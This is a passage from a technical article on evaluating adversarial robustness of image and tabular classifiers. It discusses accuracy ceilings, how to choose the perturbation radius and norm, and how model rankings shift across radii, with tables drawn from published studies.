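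where d is the number of features. With κ = 0.1, this is 0.55ε for two features but only about 0.0005ε for a CIFAR-10 image. The ceiling for CIFAR-10 accordingly rises to about 91%, and the best trained network comes within 0.2 points of it. This is of little use against a deliberate attacker, who needs to find only one misclassified point. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that the class probabilities behind such ceilings can be hard to obtain, and they suggest density estimation or a fresh assessment of the data as substitutes.

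### Perturbations that change what people see

A robustness test keeps an image's original label however the attacker alters the image. If a perturbation turns a 3 into something that people read as a 5, the test still counts a classifier's answer of 5 as an error.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured how often this can happen on MNIST. Their automatic method searched the training set for the image of another digit closest to a test image, allowing small rotations and shifts, and perturbed the test image toward it. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the radius. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people gave the image the same new label.

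| L-infinity radius | Automatic method | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Everyone agreed on the labels of 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% of people agreed on the other two.

At a radius of 0.3, the ceiling for the MNIST training images is still 100%, but a classifier that agreed with these people could score only about 74%, and at 0.4 only about 12%, because its answer would count as wrong on every image whose digit had changed. These percentages are rough because they come from 50 handmade images, but the drop from 0.3 to 0.4 is far too large to be chance.

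More data might not close this gap. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinite dataset of centred, straightened digits like MNIST's would lack the altered digits. A change of meaning can appear in the conflict graph only if some sample shows the new meaning.

A model can therefore be robust on images where its answer should change. One network was proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy on the test set at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it counts keeping the original label as success even when people would label the altered image differently. Tramèr and colleagues also found that networks trained at larger radii matched human labels less often on altered digits.

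Such a network can rely on a shortcut. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives large perturbations, though it hardly defines an 8. Tramèr and colleagues construct a population where one feature, equal to −0.5 or 0.5, determines the true class, so a change slightly above 0.5 can reverse the class. A second feature, equal to −1 or 1, happens to match the class in nearly all of the cleaned-up data. A classifier that uses only the second feature has almost perfect robust accuracy at ε = 0.99. The ceiling at that radius is therefore close to 100%, even though the true class can change at just over half that radius.

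When Tramèr and colleagues let the training attacker also rotate and shift the digits, networks were harder to make robust at large radii, and their labels matched people's more often. They still did worse on the altered digits than an undefended network. A tester could include the same rotations and shifts in the allowed regions before building the conflict graph. This would add conflicts and lower the ceiling, though perhaps not by enough.

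*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks at the customary radius of 8/255 changed the meaning of some CIFAR-10 images. The paper's best network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, misclassifying 2,629 attacked test images. Three people and GPT-4 labelled those images and said how confident they were. The people then labelled the unattacked versions.

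The people averaged about 64% on the attacked images, 25% lower than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 got 44% of the difficult images right, so the same calculation gives 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 images no longer matched their labels. They counted an image as valid if two of the four raters, or one confident person, gave the original label. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

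The paper gives a figure of roughly 10% invalid data, but 727 images are 7.3% of the test set. The rest of the human error includes ordinary mistakes on small, difficult pictures. A classifier that agrees with people could therefore reach about 93% accuracy on these attacked images, while the ceiling for the training images is 100%. The estimate comes from three raters, all members of the research team. The attack also targeted the network, and one that targeted people might change more labels.

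A later paper, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), also disputes the assumption that a perturbation of 8/255 never changes the class people see. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people spotted perturbations of that size more than 80% of the time, but noticing a change doesn't mean seeing another class. For example, in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people correctly labelled more than 93% of ImageNet pictures overlaid with geometric masks, which are not L-infinity perturbations, although several models did much worse. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), it is an open question whether robustness at small radii carries over to large perturbations that leave the label the same.

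When altered images keep their original labels, the sample ceiling is therefore too high for any classifier that labels images as people do. If testers instead scored each altered image against the label people would give it, the sample ceiling would be too low, because two conflicting samples would no longer force an error. A classifier could correctly label an altered image that both samples can become by giving it the label people give it.

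### What trained models can reach

The ceiling also overestimates the accuracy of trained models, as the small decision trees showed, because it allows any classifier, even one that knows the labels. How far neural networks fall below the ceiling varies even between versions of the same dataset.

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered MNIST while keeping every digit readable. In one version they blurred the edges of the strokes, and in another they rounded every pixel to black or white. They then reduced the contrast of the original and the black-and-white digits until their classes were as far apart as those of the blurred digits, and trained a new network on each version. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 0.3.

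| Distance between classes | Blurred | Original, reduced contrast | Black and white, reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

The distance in this table is an average L2 distance to nearby images of other classes, so equal distances don't guarantee equal ceilings under the L-infinity norm. For two of the columns, though, we can calculate the training ceilings from measurements by Yang and colleagues. Original training digits of different classes differ by at least 0.737 in some pixel, and the strongest contrast reduction multiplies this by 0.932, so no conflict appears below ε = 0.34. Rounding puts such digits exactly 1 apart, and reducing the contrast leaves them at least 0.79 apart, so no conflict appears below ε = 0.39. Both versions therefore have a training ceiling of 100% at ε = 0.3, yet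 their robust accuracies differ by three to four points.

Differences can be much larger on CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues pushed pixel values towards 0 and 1, which makes the colours harsher but leaves the objects recognisable. At one strong setting, ordinary training reached 92.9% clean accuracy, compared with 95.0% on the original images. Adversarial training reached 79.4% robust accuracy at 8/255, up from 43.2% on the originals.

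Changing a dataset can lower clean accuracy while raising robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues reduced the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST to outlines, clean accuracy after ordinary training fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but robust accuracy after adversarial training rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

Their experiments with network size separate two reasons for falling short of the ceiling. These are the results for the original CIFAR-10 images at 8/255:

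| Relative width of the network | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32.4% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 50.4% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 90.3% | 43.2% |

The narrowest network can't fit the training images under attack. The widest comes within ten points of the ceiling on those images but does no better than the medium one on new images. More training images helped, and robust test accuracy was still rising when Ding and colleagues reached the full training set.

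Bartoldson and colleagues later trained their best network on 500 million samples, mostly artificial images from generative models, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy. From many smaller training runs, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and perfect artificial data. They estimated that matching the human score with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available in 2024.

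## How a fixed radius can mislead, and other ways to choose it

A radius can mislead even when a tester has read it off a ceiling curve. Scaling and encoding determine what an attacker can do at a given ε, and changing ε by a few grey levels can reverse the ranking of two models. Several other rules choose a radius without computing a ceiling, and each guarantees something different.

### One outlier can change the attacker

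Min-max scaling uses each feature's most extreme values to set its scale. Suppose the ten-sample example, whose values run from 0 to 1, gains an eleventh sample at 10. Dividing by the new range squeezes the original samples into the interval from 0 to 0.1. A radius of 0.02 was a fiftieth of the range they cover, and is now a fifth.

The effect on the ceiling curve depends on the outlier's class:

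| | Original ten samples | With a class B outlier | With a class A outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-effect range ends at | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Ceiling at ε = 0.02 | 100% | 64% | 64% |
| Majority share | 60% | 55% | 64% |
| Majority-optimal range starts at | 0.175 | 0.46 | 0.0175 |

The attacker can't force any errors below ε = 0.02, but at that radius it can force four. If the outlier belongs to the smaller class, B, the ceiling also stays above the majority share until ε = 0.46, because no A sample conflicts with the outlier at smaller radii.

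Choosing the radius from the curve largely corrects for this when there is only one feature, because the radii at which the original samples come into conflict shrink along with the scale. This doesn't work with several features. For example, an extreme income compresses the differences between ordinary incomes but doesn't affect the age column. A radius large enough to matter for age then lets the attacker set income to almost any ordinary value, so no single ε suits both columns.

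A tester can avoid the problem by scaling each feature with a range that doesn't depend on a few rows, such as the distance between its 5th and 95th percentiles, or by giving each feature its own limit in its original units. Only two of the blood donors who did not return had donated more than 24 times. If the donation count were capped at 24, ε = 0.1 would allow a change of 2.3 donations instead of 4.9.

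### Categories that the attacker can't reach

One-hot encoding replaces a column of categories with one yes-or-no column per category. A payment from an Android phone gets a 1 in the Android column and a 0 in the iPhone column, and a payment from an iPhone gets the reverse. The two rows differ by 1 in both columns, so their L-infinity distance is at least 1 and they can't conflict below ε = 0.5, however similar their other columns are.

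Below that radius, the conflict graph falls apart into separate pieces, one for each combination of categories. If piece g contains a_g rows of one class and b_g of the other, its matching has at most min(a_g, b_g) edges, and therefore

$$\text{ceiling}(\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_g \max(a_g,b_g)\qquad\text{for every }\varepsilon<0.5 .$$

Suppose that out of 100 payments, 60 come from Android phones (40 honest, 20 fraudulent) and 40 from iPhones (10 honest, 30 fraudulent). Each class has 50 payments, so the majority share is 50%. But the ceiling can't fall below 70% until ε reaches 0.5, because a classifier that looks only at the phone gets 70 payments right and the attacker can't change the phone within a smaller radius, although a real fraudster could. A decision tree that splits the Android column at 0.5 gets the same protection, so its robust accuracy can look high for a reason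 unrelated to training.

Numbering the categories instead makes the distances between them arbitrary, unless they have a natural order. If five categories are coded as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, neighbours conflict from ε = 0.125, but the first and last don't conflict until ε = 0.5.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) suggests the L0 norm for yes-or-no features, which counts how many features the attacker changes and ignores the size of each change. If the attacker may change k features, two rows of different classes conflict when they differ in at most 2k features, because changing up to k features in each row can make them identical. The matching calculation then works as before. Swapping one phone for another should count as one change, although it alters two one-hot columns.

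The ceiling for cylinder-bands stays flat beyond ε = 0.1, more likely because the dataset has 37 features and only 277 rows than because of one-hot encoding. Vos and Verwer put the 75% point for this dataset at ε = 0.45. If the curve starts at 100%, about three quarters of the 99 minority rows have a matched partner at that radius. Each of these pairs must agree on every one-hot column, because the radius is below 0.5. The same pairs force no errors at ε = 0.1, so differences in other columns must separate most of them at that smaller radius. One-hot columns could still explain why some minority rows have no partner at 0.45.

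### Models that change places

A robustness curve plots one model's robust accuracy against the radius. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed it in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* because they considered both ε and the norm "somewhat arbitrary choices". They plot error instead of accuracy, so their curves rise. At each radius, the ceiling curve shows the highest accuracy that any robustness curve could reach on the same samples.

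Two models' curves of robust accuracy against ε can cross, so which model is more robust can depend on the radius. In the ten-sample example, the classifier with three thresholds has higher robust accuracy than the classifier with a single threshold at 0.725 when ε is 0.027, but lower robust accuracy when ε is 0.10.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) proved in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that, as ε grows, the lead in accuracy under attack can switch between two classifiers any number of times. Their construction uses a single feature and two classifiers, each with one threshold. All class 0 samples lie to the left of both thresholds and all class 1 samples to the right, so both classifiers are perfect without an attacker. The thresholds are far apart, so until ε is large, the attacker can make the classifier with the left threshold misclassify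 only class 0 samples and the other only class 1 samples. Placing the samples at staggered distances from the thresholds makes the classifiers lose accuracy in turn, which switches the lead each time. For any two lists of radii with none in common, one can build a dataset on which one classifier is more accurate at every radius in the first list and the other at every radius in the second.

Risse and colleagues found the same behaviour in small networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table converts their error rates to robust accuracy.

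| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularization for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best method at a radius of 1/255 and the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. At 8/255, two of the robust methods score below the 10% that always giving the same answer would get, so the order between them hardly matters. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results at only one radius.

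In 2026, Teymourian and colleagues still found that the ranking of defences can reverse as the radius changes. They trained 12 networks on CIFAR-10, all but a few with fast one-step methods, and tested each with projected gradient descent at radii from 3/255 to 17/255. ATAS came first at 3/255 with 74.3% accuracy and second to last at 17/255 with 6.2%. TRADES came tenth at 3/255 with 69.1% and first at 17/255 with 20.1%. Their curves cross just below 5/255, so a test only at the usual training radius of 8/255 would favour TRADES and would not show the advantage of ATAS against weaker attackers.

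A training method's rank can also depend on the radius when its networks are trained and tested at the same one. Here Teymourian and colleagues trained new networks for every column:

| Training method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORA (their own method) | 66.9% | 48.6% | 37.3% | 27.1% |
| MultiGrad | 66.5% | 48.2% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 66.4% | 48.7% | 37.5% | 29.2% |
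| ATAS | 61.5% | 41.9% | 12.1% | 8.9% |

(For MultiGrad at 8/255, their comparison across radii gives 43.3%, which matches its AutoAttack score in their main results. The table uses the score under projected gradient descent.)

At 4/255, MultiGrad is within half a point of the best method. At 16/255 it scores zero, although it still classifies 75% of the unaltered images correctly. This is the sudden collapse in robustness that affects fast training methods. The ceiling curve does not predict it, because all four radii lie in the no-effect range of the training images.

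Large rankings also change with the radius. When Scionis and colleagues moved the radius away from RobustBench's setting, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places under the L2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models they tested shifted by at least two places under L-infinity.

### Changing the norm

For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, the norm only stretches the robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues show this from the distance between an input x and the boundary, which under the L-infinity norm is

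$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\sum_j |w_j|},$$

where w contains the weights and b is the offset. Under L2, the denominator is the square root of the sum of squared weights. Only the denominator changes, and it is the same for every input, so the curve keeps its shape.

But the stretch differs between classifiers, so two linear classifiers' curves can cross under one norm and not under another. If the decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the shape of a classifier's error curve. Göpfert and colleagues placed samples at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. The L2 error jumps from zero to one at radius 1, while the L-infinity error climbs in steps.

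The ranking of two networks that Risse and colleagues tested reverses between L-infinity radius 2/255 and L2 radius 0.1, both typical for their norms. A test under one norm can also miss a nearly complete failure under another. In *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with many L-infinity attacks, and 56.5% of the images survived all of them. After they added attacks limited by the L1 norm, the sum of all pixel changes, only 3.5% survived.

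### A conclusion that held at two radii

Some conclusions hold at more than one radius. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* tests whether networks learn patterns that predict a diagnosis but that a small perturbation can reverse, and its trends held at both 4/255 and 8/255.

To isolate such patterns, the researchers perturbed each training image until a network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the images look unchanged and the new labels look wrong. A second network trained on them still reached 59% balanced accuracy on unaltered tissue images, where guessing gives 11%. On the same images, adversarially trained networks, which rely less on these patterns, scored 76%, and ordinary networks scored 89%.

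It isn't surprising that these findings held at the larger radius, because the gaps are wide and the claims concern accuracy on unaltered images. The researchers attacked the trained networks only at 4/255, so the comparison doesn't show whether a ranking under attack would have stayed the same. A second radius is most useful for close comparisons, where a small shift could reverse the result.

### What other rules guarantee

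These rules for choosing an L-infinity radius give very different values on CIFAR-10:

| Rule | Radius on CIFAR-10 | What the rule guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest radius that breaks an ordinary network | about 6/255 | One undefended network fails |
| Largest barely visible change | 16/255 | The image should keep its label, if the visual judgement is right |
| Half the class separation | 27/255 | No two samples force an error |
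| The attacker's real capabilities | depends on the application | The score describes a real threat |

Xia and colleagues chose the radius by raising it until the accuracy of an undefended network fell below 1%, which happened at 0.024 under L-infinity and 0.78 under L2. This method is quick and gives radii of comparable difficulty for different norms. But the result depends on the network and the attack, and a weaker attack would give a larger radius. It also doesn't show how well a better model could do. On tables with overlapping classes, the radius that ruins an undefended model may already lie in the majority-optimal range. If the undefended model always predicts the majority class, its accuracy never falls below that class's share of the data, so the search never ends.

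**Half the class separation.** Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, set the radius at the end of the no-effect range. Any accuracy that a model loses there is avoidable in principle. (Strictly, the radius should be just below half the separation.)

They tested random noise instead of attacks, and measured the relative loss

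$$\frac{\text{accuracy with noise}-\text{clean accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}} .$$

On CIFAR-10, noise of up to 27/255 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 91.7% to 59.3%, a loss of 35%. A network trained with noise of up to 0.07 lost only 0.4% from its clean accuracy of 88.6%. A network trained with noise at the full radius gained 2.5%, because it correctly classified some noisy images that it had misclassified without noise.

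Networks withstand random noise far more easily than deliberate attacks. The network that Shaeiri and colleagues trained at a radius of 32/255 had 16% accuracy under attack. Even with random noise, Siedel and colleagues found no special effect at half the separation. The training noise that gave the best clean accuracy was about a tenth of that distance on CIFAR-10 and nearly twice that distance on a two-dimensional dataset. They recommend testing with the corruptions a system will actually encounter, when those are known.

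Where a table contains contradictory rows, as the blood-donor table does, the rule gives a radius of zero. The separation also varies greatly between datasets. In subsets of up to 10,000 images, Risse and colleagues measured 0.88 for MNIST, 0.36 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. Both images can be perturbed, so the first conflict appears at half the separation. For their CIFAR-10 subset this is about 0.135, well below the radius of about 0.25 at which they write that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness becomes unavoidable. For the traffic signs it is about 0.035, just above the customary 8/255 (about 0.031).

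**Human perception.** Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, chose two limits by looking at perturbed CIFAR images. They judged a perturbation of 16/255 barely detectable, and found the class hard to recognise at 30/255. Only the second limit directly concerns whether the original label is still right, and a fair test needs a radius safely below it. The first limit also looks too high, since people in a later experiment usually noticed perturbations half that size.

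No single radius can match human perception exactly. Göpfert and colleagues point out that how easily people notice a change depends on the image, whereas a norm assigns the same change the same size on every image.

Carlini and colleagues recommend starting from a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The size of a change may not matter. For example, someone disguising malware can rewrite as much of the program as they like, provided it still does its job. Xia and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker altering images has no reason to stay within a fixed radius if a larger change also goes unnoticed.

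Carlini and colleagues still consider tests that limit changes by a norm useful. A model that passes such a test may fail against a realistic attacker, but they think a model that fails the test will almost certainly fail against the attacker too. This argument works best for images, where nearly any small change to the pixels gives a valid picture. In a table, a change within the limit may produce a row that can't exist, and a model's failure on such rows reveals little about how it would perform against a real attacker.

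### Informative and realistic radii

The main weakness of choosing radii from the accuracy ceiling is that a radius that separates good training methods from bad ones may not match any real attacker. The 25-50-75% rule uses only the samples' labels and the distances between samples, and doesn't account for what an attacker can do. The method that does best at ε = 0.45 on the breast-cancer data has solved a demanding mathematical problem, but hospitals may not face attacks like the ones it was tested against.

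The ceiling is still useful if the tester chooses the radius on other grounds. The tester first sets the radius based on what the attacker can change, then checks whether the ceiling at that radius still allows an informative test.

Suppose two pathologists may differ by one point on each breast-cancer score. That gives a radius of 1/9, or 0.11, well below the rule's smallest radius of 0.28. The accuracy ceiling is roughly 91% at 0.28, so it is at least that high at 0.11, while always predicting the majority class would give 65%. Conflicts between samples therefore don't rule out a good model at the realistic radius, and the tester can use it.

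In the blood-donor data, if donors may misstate their number of donations by one, the radius is 1/49, or just over 0.02. At that radius, the ceiling has apparently fallen at least three quarters of the way to the majority share, to about 80%. Any model can then gain at most about four percentage points over always predicting "will not donate".

If the ceiling at a realistic radius equals the majority share, reducing ε would improve the scores only by assuming a weaker attacker than the real one. It is more sensible to change the problem, for example by adding features the attacker can't alter or by verifying some entries so the attacker can no longer change them. A tester can use the per-feature limits in the conflict graph to estimate how much each remedy would help before training anything.

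A low ceiling on a large, representative sample settles more than a high one, which can simply reflect a shortage of rows.

### From one radius to a whole curve

Publishing a single test radius also gives developers a target. Risse and colleagues plotted robustness curves for networks trained at ε = 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and found that both curves change slope at about that radius. They suggest training may have pushed the decision boundary just far enough to pass the test. Detecting this requires the full curve, because a score at ε = 0.1 doesn't show how accuracy changes at other radii.

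Running a separate attack at every radius is slow. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify an input. Let d(x) be the size of the perturbation it finds, with d(x) = 0 if the model already misclassifies x. The whole curve then follows from one list of distances:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : d(x_i)>\varepsilon\,\}.$$

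For example, if the distances for five images are 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09, robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.015, 40% at 0.031 and 20% at 0.05. The attack may miss a smaller perturbation, so the distances can be too large and the curve too high. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance for each image reduces this error. If a second attack finds a perturbation of size 0.03 for the fourth image, the accuracy at 0.031 drops to 20%.

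Scionis and colleagues build such combinations under a fixed computing budget, and these were at least as strong as AutoAttack on most of the 13 defences they tested. They also rank models by their total gap to the "defence frontier", which is the highest robust accuracy that any tested model reaches at each radius. The frontier rises when someone adds a better model, whereas the accuracy ceiling limits every possible classifier.

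Summarising a curve in one number doesn't fully remove the choice of radius. Bouniot and colleagues average the accuracy from zero up to a maximum radius:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon .$$

One paper compares versions of its own defence that differ in one setting. On CIFAR-10 with a maximum radius of 16/255, a setting of 10 scores 44.7% and a setting of 1 scores 44.3%. With a maximum of 30/255, the order reverses, and the scores are 28.1% and 29.7%. Averaging over radii that no attacker can reach also rewards irrelevant robustness, so a study that reports such an average should include the curve of accuracy against radius.

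### Checking the curve for errors

A full curve of accuracy against radius can reveal a faulty attack, because true robust accuracy never rises with the radius. Teymourian and colleagues show a network whose measured accuracy does rise under the one-step attack used to train it. It scores 38% at 3/255, 91% at 5/255 and 58% at 9/255. The attack tries only one point at a fixed distance from each image, and the network has learned to classify correctly near some of those points. Projected gradient descent reduces its accuracy to less than 0.2% at each of these radii.

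Carlini and colleagues advise testers to check that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing when the attacker may make very large changes. If it doesn't, the attack is probably failing. On unbalanced data, accuracy has to be compared with the share of examples in the most common class instead.

Accuracy can also fall far below chance. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots curves for eight CIFAR-10 models, and attacks that take many steps eventually reduce their accuracy to zero. Accuracy must reach zero by ε = 1 for any model whose answers vary.

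The ceiling extends this check from very large radii to every radius. If a model's measured robust accuracy exceeds a ceiling computed from the same samples, the attack has missed errors. The impossible MNIST score at ε = 0.5 was an extreme case. On tabular data, the ceiling starts to fall at much smaller radii, so the check can reveal missed errors at ordinary test radii.

### Plotting the model, the ceiling and the majority share

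The most useful plot has the radius on the horizontal axis and three lines: the accuracy ceiling, the model's robust accuracy and the majority share. These are the values for the ten samples and the classifier that answers B above 0.85:

| Radius ε | Accuracy ceiling | Single threshold at 0.85 | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.027 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
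| 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.16 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The classifier scores 0.8 at each of the first three radii, but the gap between that score and the best achievable one changes. Without an attacker, a better classifier could get two more samples right, while at ε = 0.04 none could do better. The classifier only ties with the constant answer at 0.10 and does worse than it at 0.16. Another classifier could still beat the constant answer at both of those radii, but none could at 0.20.

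The tester should compute all three lines on the same samples and mark the realistic radius and any training radius with vertical lines. A second horizontal scale in the original units, such as donations or grey levels, makes the attacker's strength easier to judge. If the features have different units, a short table can show how much change ε allows in each one instead. The caption needs to state the norm, the scaling and the encoding of any categories, since changing any of these can change the ceiling.

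For CIFAR-10, the ceiling would be almost flat, near 100%, at all the usual radii, but the majority share would still be informative. At 17/255, ATAS's score of 6.2% would appear below the majority-share line at 10%, which is the accuracy of a classifier that gives every picture the same label.
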